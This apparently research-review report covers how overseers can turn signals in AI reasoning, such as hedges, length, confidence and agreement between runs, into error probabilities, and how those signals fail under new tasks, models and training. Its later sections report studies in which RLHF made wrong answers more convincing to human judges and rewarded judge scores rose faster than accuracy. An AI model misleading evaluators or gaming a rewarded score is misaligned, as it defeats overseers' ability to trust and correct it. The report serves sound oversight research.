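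With only one signal, the model reproduces the likelihood ratios. For the hedges in the factual answers, b₀ is −0.40 and the weight is 0.97, so an answer with a hedge has log odds of 0.57, or a 64% chance of error. Where errors are rarer, an overseer can keep the weight and lower b₀ to match the new error rate, provided the likelihood ratios stay the same.

The model can be simple. When Grünefeld and colleagues compared a logistic model with a more flexible method, the logistic model did better in nine of ten cases, though often by a small margin.

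Weights fitted to one model can be badly wrong for another. In Althoubi's data, higher token confidence in the final answer was weak evidence that the answer was right when Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, but weak evidence that it was wrong when the same model reasoned first. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before stating it, so a high probability at that point may show only how firmly it has settled.

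When weights fitted to one model are applied to another, calibration gets worse even when the ranking remains useful. Althoubi fitted a combination of signals to Gemma 3 and applied it to another family of models, Olmo 3. The expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for weights fitted to Olmo 3 itself. An overseer who can't refit the weights for a new model can still use the combined score to rank its answers, but not as a probability.

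### Accept, review or discard

Once a signal has become a probability of error, the right choice depends on the costs. Suppose that a right answer is worth $100 and that accepting a wrong one costs $300. An expert can review an answer for $20 and always catches an error. If p is the probability of error, the overseer's average gains are

> accept: 100(1 − p) − 300p
>
> review: 100(1 − p) − 20
>
> discard: 0

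Reviewing an answer is better than accepting it when 300p is more than 20, or p is above 6.7%, and better than discarding it when p is below 80%. In general, an overseer should review rather than accept when the chance of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an accepted error. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, this threshold rises from 6.7% to 8.3%.

The model that is wrong 5% of the time gets 10.5% of its hedged answers wrong and 4.3% of the rest. The threshold falls between these two rates, so the overseer should review only the hedged answers. The table shows the average result for 1,000 answers.

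| | Reviews | Errors accepted | Cost of reviews and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 50 | $15,000 |
| Review hedged answers | 118 | 37.7 | $13,700 |
| Review 118 random answers | 118 | 44.1 | $15,600 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

Reviewing the hedged answers saves about $1,300, or 9%, compared with accepting everything. This weak signal is useful because the threshold lies between the two probabilities. With a $20 review, that is true only if an accepted error costs between about $190 and $470. If errors cost less, the overseer should accept every answer, hedged or not, and if they cost more, the overseer should review every answer.

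Discarding an answer because of a poor reasoning score is harder to justify. The score would have to raise the chance of error from 5% to more than 80%, which takes a likelihood ratio above 76. Discarding makes more sense when review is expensive or impossible, or when the overseer has plenty of other answers to use.

Running the model again is another option, and it works better for some errors than others. Subhnil and colleagues restarted wrong traces from many points to see where a right answer was still reachable. They also tested a probe that flags an answer if its estimated chance of being right is below 50%. For the larger model, the probe missed 47% of the wrong traces where a right answer was still reachable from every point checked, and 81% of those that had been on course until a single step ruined them. The probe is therefore better at catching errors that another attempt might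 fix.

### Weighting several answers

An overseer who has several answers or forecasts can combine them and give more weight to the better-reasoned ones. Karvetski and colleagues tested a simple version of this with human forecasts from the ACE tournament. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, provided that all 30 had arrived within two weeks of the question opening. They then kept all 30, the best 20 or the best 10 according to some indicator, and took the mean or median of those.

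Choosing forecasts by who made them produced the clearest gains, and the best indicators were forecasters' accuracy in the previous season and their average reasoning score. Choosing forecasts by their individual scores helped little, especially with the median, even though that score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues' explanation is that the score for a single forecast mostly identifies bad forecasts, and a median already limits their effect. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.90, and it doesn't happen. The mean is 0.31, with a Brier score of 0.096. Without the last forecast, the mean falls to 0.16 and its Brier score to 0.026. The median is 0.20 with all five forecasts and 0.175 without the last one, so its Brier score only improves from 0.040 to 0.031.

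For the result for authors, each forecaster's average reasoning score came from the whole current season, including rationales written after the forecasts in question. Someone combining forecasts early in a season wouldn't have those later rationales. They could use rationales from earlier questions instead, without knowing any outcomes, but the experiment didn't test this.

Giving more weight to forecasts with more distinct reasons would be simpler, but the number of reasons would probably rise with the length of the reasoning, which barely predicts the accuracy of single forecasts. This weighting would also reward a model for listing weak reasons.

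Weighting works poorly for repeated answers from one model. Althoubi compared a plain majority vote with seven ways of weighting the votes by confidence signals, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If eight votes split six to two, the two dissenting answers must average more than three times the weight of the other six to win, and few signals vary that much.

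These tests covered weighted votes, so they don't rule out picking a single trace, as Feng's group did with the Failed-Step Fraction. Iwase and colleagues had more success weighting votes by how often an answer came back when the model rewrote the end of its trace. Their weighted vote typically matched a plain vote's best accuracy while using less than a quarter of the text. Rewriting the end produces new evidence about an answer, while most of the signals Althoubi tested rely only on text the model has already written.

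### Why copies of a model aren't independent votes

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and five runs all say yes. If the runs were independent, each would multiply the odds of yes by 0.7 / 0.3, so five would turn even odds into a 98.6% chance of yes. But if the runs always agree because they make the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%. For repeated answers from one model, the chance falls somewhere in between.

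A standard formula gives a sense of how much the repeats are worth when an overseer averages several estimates. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of r with each other, together they are worth

> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth about 1.8, and no number of further copies can bring the total to more than 2.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model answers a question wrongly six times, giving 12 four times and 15 twice, then 14 of the 30 ordered pairs match, or 47%. The study ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so nothing else about the models changed. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on two of the benchmarks.

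| | Wrong answers that match, reasoning off | Wrong answers that match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 38% | 51% |
| Four-option science questions | 65% | 77% |

If the wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons of model size and benchmark. It also made them rarer, and the average share of questions with mostly wrong answers fell from 37% to 14%, so voting by the reasoning versions didn't become less effective overall.

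Agreement between runs can mislead an overseer when nearly every run gives the same wrong answer. Althoubi cites a finding from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The percentage is approximate because students ran the model separately for a course and didn't record its exact version.

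An overseer should treat agreement between a model's runs as one signal and measure its reliability on questions with known answers. If the model's unanimous answers to similar questions have been right 80% of the time, the overseer should be about 80% confident in a new unanimous answer, whether it came from five runs or fifty. A model's judgment of reasoning written by a copy of itself needs the same check, because both may treat the same false step as correct.

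Agreement, hedges and stated confidence all depend on uncertainty showing in the model's output, so they can all miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and confidently. Thoria and colleagues call one such case a committed failure, in which a model settles on a wrong approach early and repeats it in every run. Checking the reasoning against a source or the rules of arithmetic doesn't depend on the model expressing uncertainty, so this kind of score is the most likely to add information when every run agrees. Ye and Durrett's early results with GPT-3 give this some support, because checking rationales against the supplied text improved on the model's own probabilities.

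## How new tasks and further training can break the signal

An overseer who fits a reasoning score to checkable questions won't find out if the score stops working on uncheckable ones, because noticing a failure requires knowing the right answers.

Checkable questions also usually have short, definite answers, like those in quizzes and mathematics competitions, while uncheckable ones often call for judgment. The closest we can get to a direct test is to fit a score to one set of checkable questions and try it on another. This gives some idea of how much less accurate the score becomes when the questions change, but the drop may be larger for uncheckable questions.

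The questions aren't the only thing that can change after fitting. A set of old questions with known answers helps to find the cause.

| What changed | How to isolate it | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | Give the same model new questions with known answers | The score implies the wrong probabilities, and may also rank answers less well |
| The model | Give the new model the old questions | A feature appears at a different rate, or its link with errors weakens or reverses |
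| Training that acted on the text | Give the old questions to versions of one model from before and after the training | The average score rises much more than accuracy |

Outsiders rarely have versions of a model from before and after a particular round of training, so they can usually see that a new model writes differently but not why.

### New questions for the same model

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether hedges indicate the same accuracy across seven question sets. For each of seven models, they measured how often answers with a particular hedge, such as "fairly certain", were right, then used that figure to predict the accuracy of new answers with the same hedge. The expected calibration error averaged 8.2 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from a different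 one. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave an error of 16.6 points, with no fitting to earlier answers.

When a model used a given hedge, its accuracy tended to follow its accuracy on the whole question set (average correlation 0.76). For example, answers marked "fairly certain" might be right 92% of the time on an easy set and 55% on a hard one. An overseer who learned from easy questions how reliable the phrase is would then trust it far too much on hard ones, and questions the overseer can't check are often hard.

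Some newer models are less affected by a change of task. In Liu and Cohan's tests, which measured agreement among a model's own answers instead of accuracy, the typical error for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 0.08 to 0.12 when the task changed. But this model's different hedges all went with nearly the same level of confidence, so a reader could learn little from them even without a change of task.

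Length loses even more of its predictive power on new tasks. Althoubi compared each signal's AUROC on the mathematics problems used for fitting with its AUROC on four other benchmarks. Length's AUROC fell in all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22. The answer format seems to matter a lot, because length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses lower every signal's AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but they can't fully explain the drop, since the token probabilities of the full output became more predictive on the other benchmarks in six of the eight models.

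Activation probes have the same weakness. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on several small question sets, on topics such as cities or medals, some transferred well to other sets and some didn't. Most of the probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. The researchers concluded that some probes had learned cues specific to their question set rather than a general sign of correctness.

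When a score still ranks answers well, a small number of marked answers can be enough to fix its probabilities. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a small Qwen3 model to predict whether other models' answers were right, using marked answers that eight models gave to exam questions in many subjects. On trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as a predictor trained on trivia (0.895), but its expected calibration error was much higher (0.105 compared with 0.023). Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia answers, or roughly 700, reduced the error to 0.031.

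This repair needs marked answers to the new questions, which an overseer doesn't have when nobody can check them. The overseer can then only recalibrate on the most similar questions that can be checked. The human forecasting score carried over to new questions and new people without refitting, so a large loss isn't inevitable, but both sets of questions were about forecasting. Difficulty alone can also change a signal. When problems got longer, the small models' right answers more often had invalid traces.

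### A new model on the same questions

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each of several reasoning models' answers to a standard set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its most accurate groups, which were fairly short, and 44% in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84% of the time in its longest group, only a few points below its best. A rule that flags the longest tenth of answers would catch many of DeepSeek-R1's errors but few of Qwen3's.

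Combining several signals makes the ranking more robust. When Althoubi fitted the signals' weights to one family of models and applied them to another, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86 in five of the six pairings, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 when the weights were fitted and applied to the same family. In the sixth pairing, from Gemma 3 to Qwen3, the AUROC was 0.73.

Fitting a score to many models seems to help more. Xiao and colleagues tested their predictor on two models left out of its training. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for one trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, the two approaches performed practically equally. The predictor's calibration also stayed good for both models, unlike in the move from exam questions to trivia.

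The predictor can also judge the answer from its own knowledge, so some of this success doesn't come from the reasoning. But its predictions improved when it saw the full response instead of just the chosen option, so the text also helped.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct final answers. The reward does not directly depend on the reasoning, which can become clearer, vaguer or irrelevant as long as the answers improve.

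In their study of 40 kinds of puzzle, Yu and colleagues measured how this kind of training changed the model's reasoning. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is how much the model's answer depends on its trace. They cut the trace off after each token and found the probability that the model would then give its original answer:

> CIR = average over k of D(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probabilities and is 0 when they are equal. CIR is 0 if the model stays equally sure of its answer from before it starts reasoning to the end of the trace.

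Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a trace points clearly to an answer. The researchers deleted any explicit statement of the answer and had GPT-4o mini guess the answer from the rest of the trace, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which the two guesses matched. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with some steps missing.

Training generally made the model more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections, so a step checker would have plenty to examine. On puzzles involving a series of changes to a grid of numbers, its traces could shrink to a vague plan with almost nothing to check, even as its accuracy improved.

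Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate a few traces from a stronger model, then rewarded it for right answers as before. With 64 example traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and final accuracy was about the same. A model could raise SR just by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also calculated a stricter version that ignores paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

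These remedies keep the reasoning readable and relevant to the answer, which gives an overseer something to check. They don't necessarily make the reasoning a better predictor of correctness, because a clear trace that determines a wrong answer can also have high CIR and SR.

### Training that rewards approval

Many models also go through training based on people's ratings. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

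The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried a general reward model and one specialized for the task. For the programs, they used two easy tests in place of human ratings. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes for each program.

| | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
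|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialized reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed accuracy. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so people were judging wrong answers to the same questions. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which readers could easily notice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, which removed one of the few signs that have helped readers reject wrong answers in other studies.

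Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the study's code. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it didn't give the reward model the story at all. When they reproduced the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

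Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, with full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it stayed close to chance when they restored the shortened stories. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models, although they found that the code also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

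Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that a reward model that isn't given the story represents people who don't have time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended.

The original study is now weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a model usually has the information it needs. It is more informative about the extreme case where the model can't work out the answer and its grader can't check it. Training can then make the argument more convincing but is unlikely to make the answer right. Developers who train models on uncheckable questions could come close to that case even if their code has no mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, and write that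 it has already occurred in products trained on users' feedback.

### Training that rewards well-supported confidence

A reward can also discourage confidence that the written reasons don't justify. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on multiple-choice questions with three small models. In their reward, A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the model's probability for the option it chose, and Q is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasoning supports that option. The judge doesn't see the correct answer.

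> R = A(1 + 0.2T) − 0.2(1 − A)C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

The score T rises with confidence (C) and the support mark (Q), and falls as the gap between them grows. With a confidence of 0.9 and a support mark of 0.6, a right answer earns about 1.08 and a wrong one loses 0.21, so most of the reward still depends on being right.

After training, Xiong and colleagues tested whether surface features of the reasoning could predict correctness. The features included length, hedges, connectives such as "therefore", signs of backtracking and the share of digits. These are the AUROCs on mathematics word problems:

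| | Before training | Rewarding only right answers | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |

The paper highlights the difference between 0.592 and 0.741 for Qwen, but those figures come from two separately trained versions. CoRA improved the AUROC by 0.076 over the original Qwen, and by 0.026 and 0.001 for the other two models. On medical and elementary science questions, the AUROCs after CoRA ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, and several were close to 0.55. Xiong and colleagues suggest that getting these questions right depends more on knowledge that doesn't show in the wording.

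Rewarding models only for right answers lowered the AUROC in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. This fits the idea that such a reward leaves the stated reasoning unconstrained, but most of the changes were small. Each model trained on only 200 questions, and the researchers say firmer conclusions may need more data and repeated runs.

They also fitted a new classifier to each version of each model, so the results show how much information the text contained after training, but not whether a classifier fitted before training would have kept working.

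The judge's mark was part of the reward, so it better shows what can happen to a rewarded score. On the medical questions, CoRA raised Gemma's accuracy from 52% to 56%, while its average mark from a judge not used in training rose from 0.81 to 0.94. Even if every right answer received a perfect mark, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.87. For the original model, that minimum was 0.61. The other two judges gave lower marks, but their averages also rose, by about 9 and 12 points.

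### When wrong answers gain the feature too

A simpler, invented example shows how further training can affect the signal. A model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both before and after training that encourages it to end its reasoning by checking the answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a check | 420 of 700 (60%) | 665 of 700 (95%) |
| Wrong answers with a check | 60 of 300 (20%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
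| Accuracy of answers with a check | 87.5% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy of answers without one | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.53 |

A missing check is as strong a warning as before, but it now applies to 65 answers instead of 520. The presence of a check is now almost meaningless. An overseer who still relied on the old accuracy of 87.5% would expect about 117 errors among the 935 answers with a check, but there would be 270.

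The overseer could notice that something had changed without marking any answers, because the share of answers with a check would jump from 48% to 94%. This also works on questions whose answers can't be verified. A jump is a good reason to test the score again, but it doesn't prove that the signal has weakened, since the model might have become more accurate.

### Keeping a score in working order

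Retesting a score requires a steady supply of new questions that someone can check. Recalibration results from Xiao and colleagues are good evidence that a modest number of marked answers can correct a score's probabilities. Choosing the questions takes more judgment, because no study has measured how closely they must resemble the ones no one can check. One option is forecasts that will soon resolve, and another is a random sample of the overseer's real tasks that an expert can spend days checking. New questions are safer than published ones, which may end up in a model's training data.

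The evidence is strongest for re-estimating a score after each model release, because the relationship of length, token confidence and hedges to correctness has differed between models. The test has to be large enough to detect a change. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each test, a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.55 would stand out, but a fall to 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

The advice to leave the score out of the training reward rests mostly on reasoning, not direct tests. None of these studies put a validated reasoning score into a reward and measured its AUROC before and after. The closest evidence is that CoRA's marks rose far more than accuracy did for Gemma on medical questions. But the extra rewards tested by Yu and colleagues made reasoning easier to check, and a ban on rewarding any quality of the text would lose that benefit. A sensible compromise is for developers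 to reward one measure and keep a different one for testing. They should also avoid using the test measure to choose examples for the model to imitate, since that would train the model on it indirectly. An overseer outside the company can only ask whether the developers have done this.

An overseer should stop using a score when it no longer improves on evidence that is easier to get, as measured in tests on new questions. Exactly when to stop is again a matter of judgment, because none of these studies tracked a score across several model releases. A reasonable approach would be to set a rule in advance, such as dropping the score if it shows no improvement over that evidence in two consecutive tests, provided that each test includes enough wrong answers to detect an improvement.
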